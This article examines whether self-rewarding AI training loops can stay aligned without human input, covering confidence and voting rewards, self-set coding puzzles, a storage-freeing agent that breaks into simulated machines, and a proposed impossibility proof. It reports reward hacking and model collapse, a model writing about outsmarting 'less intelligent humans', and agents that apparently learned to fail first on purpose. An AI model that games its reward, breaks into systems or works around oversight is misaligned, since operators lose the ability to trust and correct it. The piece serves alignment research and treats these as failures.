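# Can a self-rewarding AI loop without human supervision stay aligned, and what oversight would it need?

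## What is a self-sustaining loop, and what supervision does it lack?

In a self-sustaining loop, an AI agent repeatedly sets its own goals, acts on them, scores the results and changes itself according to those scores, with no human input after the start. The agent is usually a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and often images too) with tools and memory that let it work through a task in several steps.

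Most training of such models depends on people. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and is scored on how well it does, someone has to decide what to try and what counts as doing well. People write the tasks, rate the answers, or supply correct answers for comparison. This work is slow and expensive, and it gets harder as the tasks outgrow what the raters can judge, so researchers have handed more of it to the models. This raises a worry, because even flawed human ratings carry information about what people want. Without them, something else has to keep the model's behavior in line with what people want, or someone has to notice when it no longer is.

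### One cycle, in words and in symbols

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of VisPlay, a method for training models that reason about images. The model receives images without captions or answers. One part of it, the Questioner, makes up questions about them, and the model answers each question several times. Nobody ever tells the model whether an answer is true, so the method treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the answers that agree with it. An optimiser, the program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round starts with the changed model.

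Jiang writes a cycle of any such loop as a chain, here slightly simplified:

$$H_k \xrightarrow{\;\sigma\;} g_k \xrightarrow{\;\pi_{A_k}\;} D_k \xrightarrow{\;V\;} V(D_k) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} A_{k+1}$$

The index $k$ counts cycles, and $A_k$ is the agent at the start of cycle $k$. The history $H_k$ holds the agent's earlier versions, their attempts and their scores. A goal sampler $\sigma$ draws a batch of goals $g_k$, and may use the history to do so. The agent acts on the goals under its current policy $\pi_{A_k}$ (its rule for choosing what to do next), producing a batch of recorded attempts $D_k$. A feedback function $V$ scores the attempts. An update rule $f$ then takes the agent, the history, the attempts and the scores, and returns the next agent, $A_{k+1}$. In VisPlay, $\sigma$ is the Questioner, $V$ is the vote and $f$ is the optimiser. The update can change the network, but it can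 also write a lesson into long-term memory, add a tool or rewrite a prompt, so long as the agent behaves differently afterwards.

Jiang then sets four conditions for calling a loop autonomous:

- Autonomy: the goals, scores and updates use no annotation, verdict or approval that a person adds while the loop runs, and no person takes over the controls. DAgger, a method in which an expert supplies corrective actions during training, fails this condition.
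- Freshness: the agent learns from what its current version does. A dataset that someone collected earlier does not count.
- Durability: the change outlasts the task at hand. In Self-Refine a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, but nothing carries over to the next task.
- Recurrence: the changed agent goes round again, at least once.

A loop can meet all four conditions while drawing tasks from a fixed list and scoring them with a fixed program, as SimpleVLA-RL does when it trains robot-control models against success tests in a simulator. Jiang therefore adds a further condition, self-reference, which requires the agent itself to supply at least one of the goal sampler, the feedback function and the update rule. VisPlay meets this condition because its agent supplies both the questions and the scores.

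Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary more loosely in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. They require updates that come from the agent's own experience, persist, and involve some exploration the agent initiates. They allow people to stay involved because they regard fully autonomous self-evolution as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". The hard questions about alignment arise in the strictest cases, where the agent supplies both the tasks and the scores. A loop is much less risky if it passes Jiang's test only because the agent picks its own exercises, while a fixed program marks them.

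### Who supplies each part

Such a loop can be compared with two more familiar kinds of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent is trained to get high scores from the reward model. In training with a verifier, a program checks each outcome against a fixed rule, for instance by running tests on code.

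| Part | Training on human preferences | Training with a fixed verifier | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | People | People write the pool, a fixed program usually draws from it | The agent |
| Actions | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Scores | A reward model that imitates people's judgements | A fixed program | The agent |
| Update rule | A fixed program | A fixed program | Usually a fixed program, sometimes the agent |
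| Starting model, prompts, environment | People | People | People |

The bottom row is the same in every column. Jiang calls everything that people settle before the first cycle the bootstrap, and it still decides a great deal in a loop that otherwise runs itself. The starting model learned from human writing, and in many cases its developers had already tuned it on human preferences. Prompts describe what a good question or answer looks like. The environment limits what the agent can try and which consequences are recorded, so an unrecorded side effect cannot lower any score. The update rule sets how much a single score can change the agent. Even VisPlay, which uses no labels, relies on images that somebody chose and an optimiser that somebody wrote.

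Jiang's autonomy condition allows an answer key, or a judge model that people trained and then froze, provided they finished it before the loop started. It also allows a person to put objects back in place between a robot's attempts, since that changes the surroundings and not the learning. A self-sustaining loop therefore lacks only new human signals once it is running, which is a narrower lack than "no human supervision" suggests. Any information it has about human wishes was there at the start or can be worked out from what it already has.

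Later versions also inherit faults. When a frozen copy of the agent does the scoring, Jiang counts it as part of the agent because the two share a lineage. Jiang also notes reports that models acting as judges favour their own output, and this bias plausibly passes to later versions.

### Supervision and oversight

Human involvement can mean either supervision or oversight, and arguments about self-sustaining loops go wrong when they confuse the two. Supervision is the human-derived signal that trains the agent, such as labels, demonstrations or preference ratings. Oversight is the ability of people, or of systems answerable to them, to watch, correct and stop the agent, whatever it trains on.

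A system can have supervision without oversight, or oversight without supervision. Suppose a company retrains a chatbot every night on its users' thumbs-up ratings and nobody looks at the result. That system has plenty of supervision but almost no oversight. The reverse is true when a team runs a VisPlay-style loop, tests every round on questions the model did not write, and stops the run when the scores look strange. Jiang's formal account allows for this kind of test, which measures progress on a fixed set of goals outside the goal sampler's control so that an agent cannot appear to improve by setting itself easier work.

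*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts systems by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. A loop with a human on it can lack supervision entirely, and this arrangement deserves the most attention because it reduces human labelling while still letting people intervene.

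If a person must approve each new version before it takes effect, the approval is best treated as both oversight and supervision. It breaks autonomy under Jiang's condition because the update depends on a human verdict. As supervision, though, it carries little information. Each yes or no conveys at most one bit about what people want, so a hundred cycles convey at most a hundred bits. This kind of approval can block a bad version, but it can hardly teach the agent what a good one would be.

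### What it means to stay aligned

An agent is aligned with human intent when it does what the people who set up the loop would want, on both training tasks and new ones, and stays within the limits they would want it to respect. Alignment requires more than success at tasks, because an agent can get better at programming while becoming more willing to deceive its users.

Jiang's notation covers the narrower, task-level part of this. The loop works to increase the score $V$, but it succeeds only if it increases an idealised reward $R$, which represents what the task was meant to achieve and which the loop cannot observe directly. Jiang measures the gap between them with $F$, the share of pairs of attempts at the same goal that $V$ and $R$ rank in the same order, leaving out ties. At $F = 1$ the score ranks every such pair correctly, at $F = 1/2$ it is no better than a coin toss, and below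 $1/2$ each update pushes the agent away from what people wanted.

Suppose each attempt simply succeeds or fails, and the scorer judges a fraction $a$ of attempts correctly. If its errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then

$$F = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

A scorer that is right 80% of the time gives $F \approx 0.94$, and one that is right only 60% of the time still gives about 0.69. By these figures, even a rather poor judge looks good enough to learn from, but the result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Jiang warns that it does not hold when errors are correlated within a goal. We should expect such errors when an agent marks its own work, because the same misunderstanding can cause both the wrong answer and the mark it receives.

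Staying aligned can also mean two different things. The easier one is keeping a good goal. The agent starts out behaving as people intend, and the loop has to make it more capable without changing that. Small errors may accumulate over many cycles, but the scorer starts with the same good goal as the agent.

Correcting a bad goal is harder. An agent that scores its own answers might start with a habit of flattering users. If the habit also affects its judgement, it will give flattering answers high scores, and the loop will strengthen the habit. The scores are the loop's only source of information about $R$, so the agent can learn that flattery is unwanted only if the scores reflect this. They might, because a model that flatters users can still recognise flattery when asked to look for it. But that correction relies on something people put into the starting model, and if they put in nothing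 relevant, the loop has no basis for correcting the habit. Preserving good behaviour for ten rounds is therefore little evidence that a loop could have repaired bad behaviour.

People's intentions also change, or turn out to have been badly expressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification takes the objective as given. It records what a system improves and who checks the improvement, but not whether the criterion is still the right one.

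### How close are real systems?

Small research loops without labels, such as VisPlay, already exist. However, Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and judged that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed external standard with a human on the loop. They found few closed loops of any kind, and they consider the most consequential to be those that also rewrite their own definition of "better". The count is approximate because one person classified the papers and the collection is a sample, and it covers only work that laboratories chose to publish.

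Large AI companies work with a bigger loop, in which each cycle builds a whole new model and the tasks are the research that goes into it. Researchers call the end point, at which an AI system designs and trains its successor without people, recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, this means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while still under human supervision. Supervision here has its everyday meaning of people directing and checking the work, which falls under oversight as defined above. That same month, OpenAI described its own "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims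 to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and said it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned self-improvement.

Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remain in control, and much of the speed-up comes from their use of models as research assistants, but METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic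 co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that, according to METR's conclusions, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but differs slightly in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

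Days later Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. Meeting the threshold does not mean that the loop has closed. Speed is a poor guide to how much people still decide, because research can go twice as fast with people still choosing every direction. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction between AI that assists development and full self-improvement, in which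 an AI builds its successor without human involvement.

According to internal Anthropic figures reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of that waiting is for decisions and approvals, through which people still steer the work. Cutting these waits is also the most obvious way for a company in a hurry to save time.

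## Where does the reward come from when no person supplies it?

To reward a model without human supervision, researchers have tried running its code, measuring its confidence, taking a vote among its answers, having it grade itself, and measuring how its actions change its surroundings. These rewards differ most in whether anything outside the model can show that it is wrong. Running its code can do this, but a vote among its answers can only return one it already favoured.

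### Self-set tasks, checked by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to invent programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the puzzle and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from a few examples and a short description.

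Python checks whether a proposed puzzle is valid. The program must run without errors, return something, use no package on a list of risky ones, and give the same output when run twice. Python then checks the solver's answer. The loop started from one trivial program that returns its input.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the solver's success rate over several attempts at the puzzle:

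$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right, because the solver can learn little from it. Among other puzzles, the reward is highest for those the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and only 0.5 if it succeeds four times. This could favour puzzles that the solver can only guess at. If the answer is the last digit of a calculation too long for the solver to follow, about one guess in ten will be right, and whenever one is, the proposer gets a high reward for a puzzle that teaches the solver almost nothing.

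Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The model's average over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the puzzles were about code. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

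Training the proposer to set goals accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in a test on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. The model started at 39.8 and reached 46.8 with the full method, compared with 45.4 when only the solver was trained.

A code checker also has an advantage over the other self-rewards, because a compiler or proof checker is as reliable on an advanced model's output as on a weak one's (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). But it checks only that a program does what the task specified, and in this loop the agent wrote the task. Zhao and colleagues say the method still needs oversight, after one of their models wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

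### The model's own confidence

Many tasks have no program that can settle the answer. Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses the model's confidence instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the probabilities are nearly equal, the model has little idea what comes next. Intuitor's reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from equal:

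$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\log\frac{1/|W|}{\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, $W$ is the vocabulary, and $\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $w$ given the question and the answer so far. $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

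Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. Probabilities of 25% each would score 0, a split of 70/10/10/10 would score 0.43, and 97/1/1/1 would score 2.08. The score doesn't depend on which token gets the 97%, so a confident mistake earns as much as an equally confident correct answer.

Intuitor samples several answers to each question from a model and trains it to favour the ones it is more confident in. According to the paper's abstract, this performs as well as training against an answer key on mathematics benchmarks and generalises better to writing code. The method assumes that the model is right more often when it is confident, which is reasonable for a model that has read a lot of correct mathematics. But training also changes the model's confidence, so the model can raise its score by becoming surer of all its answers, including the wrong ones.

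*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards on Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Performance generally rose for about 20 training steps (updates to the model), then fell, eventually below its starting level. On 500 mathematics problems, one model's count of correct, properly formatted answers rose from 260 before training to 288 after 20 steps, then fell to 261 after 40.

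The early gain came from formatting. The number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289 in the first 20 steps, then fell to 261. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.) The model at first got better at putting its answer where the marking program checked for it, but it got no better at mathematics and later got worse.

Zhang and colleagues think the decline comes from overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders, became rarer during training. Instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests, gained little because they were fairly confident to begin with. But one model with heavy mathematical training kept improving, so the outcome depends a lot on what the model knows at the start.

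### A vote among the model's own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same voting rule as VisPlay: an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. The hope is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes vary, but the rule fails when mistakes lead to the same wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer 45%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote, and every sample that gives it gets the reward. Jiang's $F$, from the previous section, is 0 for this question because the vote ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

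He and colleagues work out where training then leads. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, a full optimisation against the vote would move it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists moving away from the current model. Take $\beta = 1$ for illustration. The wrong answer goes from 55% to 77% in the first round, to 90% in the second and to 96% in the third, by which time the right answer has fallen from 45% to 4%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

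With a limited number of samples, the winning answer depends partly on luck. If the model answers 32 times, the wrong answer wins outright about 65% of the time, the right answer wins about 23% of the time, and the rest are ties. Some updates therefore push the model towards the right answer, but most don't, and each update towards the wrong answer makes the next such update more likely. Taking more samples doesn't help here, because the result then reflects what the model tends to say more accurately, and the wrong answer wins more reliably.

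He and colleagues describe R-Zero, a method that combines majority voting with self-set tasks. It rewards the proposer for questions on which the solver is about 50% confident, which are good for practice but are also the ones on which a majority vote is least trustworthy.

To see how often training corrects a mistake, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. They used a confidence reward, which by their analysis reinforces the model's initial preferences much as voting does. In 22 cases, training made the model more sure of its top answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

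A second experiment looks more promising. Training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. But the model had already corrected itself on those two problems in the first experiment, so they were favourable tests, and it isn't clear how many other problems it would solve this way.

### How long these rewards help before they collapse

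Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the voting method for much longer, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the three training sets, the method matched training on the correct answers. On the hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, performance reached about 75% of the final level achieved with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed.

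The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This maximizes a reward based on a vote among the model's own answers, because the answers always agree. The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

He and colleagues then tested whether better engineering could prevent this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems with five confidence and voting rewards, tuning four training settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

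These step counts are hard to compare because a step covered 128 problems in one experiment and 16 in another. The last column below gives the approximate number of problems the model had worked through by each step, counting repeats.

| Experiment | Reward | Model | When gains ended or collapse came | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three measures of confidence | Qwen, 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | Gains ended at about 20 steps | 2,600 |
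| Shafayat and colleagues | Vote | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Gains ended at 400–600 steps | 6,400–9,600 |
| He and colleagues | Most stable settings found | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Collapse at about 1,000 steps | 70,000 |

The models and rewards also differ, so we can't tell from the table which choice delayed the collapse. The useful period can vary by a factor of more than twenty, and careful tuning postponed the collapse but didn't prevent it. All three experiments used fairly small models from one family, and much larger models may train for longer before collapsing.

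How the model collapses depends on the reward. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Averaging confidence over tokens produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models rewarded by voting or self-certainty declined more slowly. All of these are cases of reward hacking, in which the model found the easiest way to satisfy the formula.

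Several remedies helped. Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and trained against those fixed labels. This was far more stable and performed about as well, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from letting the model that supplies the labels change during training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, as did using very small sets. On a set of 30 competition questions, the model again settled on one answer per question, but its accuracy held up, apparently because it had nothing left to learn from the vote before training could do much damage.

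The simplest remedy was to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their correct answers to find the best moment to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same point. This form of oversight requires few known answers, and the training itself remains unsupervised because those answers never enter the reward.

### The model as its own judge

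Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it is hard to apply to a letter or a plan, where no two samples will match. A model can still read and grade such work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an early example from 2024, Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each request, grade them against a written rubric, and train to prefer its best-graded answer to its worst. The same model did the writing and the grading, so both changed from one round to the next.

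SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for video games, also gets its scores from a model, in this case Gemini. The developers calibrated the judge's prompt on human preferences, so those preferences have some influence on the scores even though no person rates the attempts during the loop.

When a model judges its own output, training favors whatever the judge rates highly, which can include real quality but also length, a confident tone, or the flattery discussed in the previous section. *Absolute Zero* uses Python in part because Zhao and colleagues consider such judges too unreliable for reasoning tasks. The problem is also harder to detect on open-ended work. The researchers who saw voting collapse could do so because their mathematics problems had known answers. If a model's criteria for a good letter slowly change, its grades will change with them, and there may be no answer key to reveal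 the shift.

He et al. excluded this kind of general self-judging from their analysis, so their collapse times don't apply to it. The fixed-label result from Shafayat et al. suggests freezing the judge as a precaution while the agent trains. A frozen judge can't drift, but the agent may still learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

### Effects on the environment

A reward can also come from what an action does to the world. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding an agent for increasing a number that it can influence but not easily fake, such as the disk space it controls, its social media followers or the value of its trading account. If the number is disk space, a solution that gains space "is always correct" and any other is wrong. The paper argues that this removes the need for human benchmarks, which can contain errors and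 may penalise new ideas.

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) built a loop that rewards a model for freeing up storage. They placed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in a network of simulated computers filled with files, permissions and passwords. The model explores the network, lists possible strategies and writes code to free up storage, with up to three chances to fix code that fails. The loop keeps an attempt for training if it increases available storage and discards it otherwise. After about 4,500 new examples, the loop trains the next version of the model and starts again.

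Three lines of the model each went through 13 versions. The line that trained on all its past data increased the share of available space it freed from 3.1% to 16.6%. The line that used only its three most recent datasets for most of the run rose from 3.4% to 9.0%. The third line switched to the three past datasets with the best results, climbed from 4.3% to 11.6%, and then fell to 5.7%. These figures are averages over three test runs, and many of the error margins are wide.

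The line with limited memory had already reached 8.7% by its eighth version and barely changed over the next five. This is less encouraging than Dodgson and colleagues' conclusion that the line shows indefinite improvement without people. The third line also shows that a reward from real consequences doesn't guarantee stability, since it declined after the highest-scoring data was chosen.

Storage is still a proxy for whatever the operators want, although the paper also claims that optimising a proxy is impossible in this setup because the agent gains real storage. One result suggests that the agents found unintended ways to get storage. In the first line, the share of code that eventually ran rose from 21% to 85%, while the share that ran on the first attempt rose from 11% to 55% and then was zero from the sixth version onwards. Dodgson and colleagues think that the models learned to write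 failing code deliberately because error messages and extra attempts gave them more chances to explore.

The models may instead have learned to fail first by imitation, which is a simpler explanation than strategy. When an attempt succeeded, the loop gave equal credit to every step in it, including a failed first draft, so the next version would have trained on failed drafts as though they were good examples. Either way, the behaviour came from a detail of the reward that the designers hadn't thought would matter.

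The deeper problem is that the reward is the same for deleting a temporary file as for deleting the only copy of someone's records, if both free the same amount of space. It also works against the training that makes models cautious. Dodgson and colleagues required the agent to break into neighbouring machines partly to see how long a model would take to "unlearn" its usual refusal to write destructive code.

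### Which of these rewards carry information about human intent?

Storage gain carries almost no information about what people want. People chose the quantity and described the goal in the prompt, but nothing that happens during the loop can show that they would have objected to a particular way of reaching it. A follower count or a trading account is a little different because it reflects other people's choices. But those people aren't necessarily the ones whose wishes matter, and an agent can win followers by misleading them.

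A code checker gives reliable information about what a program does. If people wrote the specification, passing would also show that the program does at least part of what they asked for. In *Absolute Zero*, the agent writes both the specification and the program, so passing doesn't show that the program does what people want. If the task were to quietly copy a user's files, a program that did so would correctly pass.

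Rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on a vote among its answers, add no outside information, so they can only strengthen tendencies the model already has. This applies to values as well as to mathematics. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 55% of the time and otherwise refuses. A loop that rewards the majority answer would train it to comply. If the percentages were reversed, the loop would train it to refuse. Such a loop could make a model more consistent, whether the model mostly behaves well or mostly behaves badly.

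A model judging its own work has the most information to draw on, since it can use whatever its earlier training and its prompt contain about people's wishes. Of these rewards, only the model's own judgment could take into account that the user wouldn't like the program that copies files, and give it a lower score. But if the judge keeps training on its own grades, each round can change the standard used in the next.

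## Can a closed loop keep human values in principle?

A loop that scores itself gets no new information about what people want. This need not matter if the agent starts with good values and keeps them, but *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) argues that it can't keep them. According to its "self-evolution trilemma", no society of AI agents can simultaneously keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from human input, and remain as safe as it was at the start. The mathematics also covers a single agent, which is a society with one member.

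### The argument for the trilemma

Wang and colleagues describe an agent after $t$ cycles by $P_t$, the probability it gives to every possible text. They describe human values in the same way, as an ideal distribution $\pi^*$ that puts nearly all its probability on a set of safe texts. Nobody could write $\pi^*$ down, but it gives them something to measure against. They measure lost safety with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Intuitor's reward:

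$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the agent matches the ideal exactly. It grows when the agent gives too little probability to texts $z$ that are likely under the ideal.

In each cycle the agents produce $N$ texts, possibly filter them with a rule of their own, and train to make those texts more likely. If $\Theta_t$ is the complete state of the system after $t$ cycles, the system is isolated when

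$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\pi^*)=P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t).$$

In words, someone who knew the system's current state could not predict the next one any better by also knowing what people value. Human values therefore reach later versions only through the starting state $\Theta_0$:

$$\pi^*\to\Theta_0\to D_1\to\Theta_1\to\cdots\to D_t\to\Theta_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the set of texts the system trains on in cycle $t$. A general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to any chain of this kind:

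$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can be above zero only if we suppose that human values could have been different, and it then measures how much the system's state reveals about which values people actually have. No version of the agent can hold more information about human values than the version before it, just as a photocopy can't contain more of a letter than the original does.

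The second half of the argument concerns how a loop might lose this information. If a behaviour has probability $q$, the chance that it appears in none of $N$ samples is

$$(1-q)^N\le e^{-Nq}.$$

If a behaviour has probability 1/1,000 and the agent trains on 1,000 samples, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. With 10,000 samples, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

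When a behaviour is missing from a cycle's training data, nothing in that cycle's training directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues conclude that rare safe behaviours tend to fade. Their probability may shift to unsafe texts or to a handful of other safe ones, and the divergence grows either way. They also ran two small loops and report that safety declined in both.

### Does the proof work?

The inequality shows that information about human values cannot grow, but it doesn't show that the information must shrink. Suppose the system stores a frozen copy of its original rules and consults them before every update. The system is still isolated, because the copy is part of its state and nobody adds to it. The information stays constant however long the loop runs.

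Wang and colleagues rule this out by making every agent retrain in every cycle. But one of their remedies is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and reset them if they have moved too far from it. If the developers saved that model before the loop started, this adds no new information about human values, so it fits the paper's definition of isolation.

A model can also keep information about human values without acting on it. An agent that knew exactly what people wanted and always did the opposite would still have all of that information. Conversely, a model's behaviour can move closer to human values without the model learning anything new about them. For example, if a model usually refuses a harmful request, rewarding the majority answer can make it refuse almost every time.

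The decline in safety comes from a separate assumption. Suppose that neither a set of behaviours $B$ nor anything similar to it appears in a cycle's training data. Wang and colleagues assume that on average

$$P_{t+1}(B)\le(1-\eta)\,P_t(B)+r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the remainder is zero, a behaviour that is missing every time falls to 12% of its starting probability within 20 cycles. If $\eta$ were 0, it wouldn't have to fall at all. The proof therefore assumes the decay that it is meant to establish. It also begins at a stage when some safe behaviour is already about as rare as one in $N$, and it doesn't show how a common behaviour would get there.

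The assumption could still be true of neural networks. If a loop trains only on programming puzzles, its data contains no requests for help with building a weapon and no refusals. A system that stored a separate response to every request would keep its refusals unchanged, but a neural network uses the same weights to produce both code and refusals, so training on one can change the other. Only experiments can show whether this weakens the refusals, and how quickly.

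The divergence is also a flawed measure of safety because it counts some harmless changes as losses. If an agent that could refuse in a thousand polite ways ends up using only one, the divergence rises even though every answer is safe. If the probability of even one acceptable sentence drops to zero, the divergence becomes infinite.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems about what AI cannot do and found that some were too specific to apply widely or depended on unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues state their assumption but claim more than it supports. In their abstract they call safe isolated evolution impossible, but their formal result shows only that such evolution "typically" makes safety worse. Jiang, writing nine months later, considers it an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property without human input. The answer determines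 whether autonomy requires giving up safety in every setting or whether the two can coexist.

### What chance alone would do

The following calculation checks how much damage missing samples cause, and it does not need the extra assumption. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation, which is a simplified independent check on their argument.

Suppose an agent produces $N$ outputs per cycle and the next version reproduces exactly the frequencies in that sample. If a fraction $x_t$ of the current agent's outputs show some behaviour, the number of examples in the sample follows a binomial distribution with mean $Nx_t$. The expected share in the next version is therefore

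$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}\mid x_t]=\frac{Nx_t}{N}=x_t.$$

On average, a behaviour's frequency does not fall. In the example of a 1-in-1,000 behaviour and 1,000 samples, the behaviour vanishes in 37% of first cycles but appears 1.58 times on average in the other 63%, so the overall average is still one appearance per 1,000 samples. The trilemma's argument is based only on the cycles in which the behaviour is missing.

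Individual runs can differ widely from this average. In this model, every behaviour eventually either disappears or reaches 100%, and its share can't change after that. Since the expected share never changes, a behaviour that starts at frequency $p$ reaches 100% with probability $p$ and disappears with probability $1-p$. Population geneticists use the same model for a gene variant that neither helps nor harms.

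Chance therefore tends to eliminate rare behaviours and preserve those that were common at the start, good or bad. The 1-in-1,000 behaviour is gone after one cycle in 37% of runs, after two cycles in 53%, after ten in about 84%, and eventually in 99.9%. But a safe behaviour that the agent shows 99% of the time has only a 1% chance of disappearing, and the unsafe alternative that makes up the other 1% will probably disappear instead.

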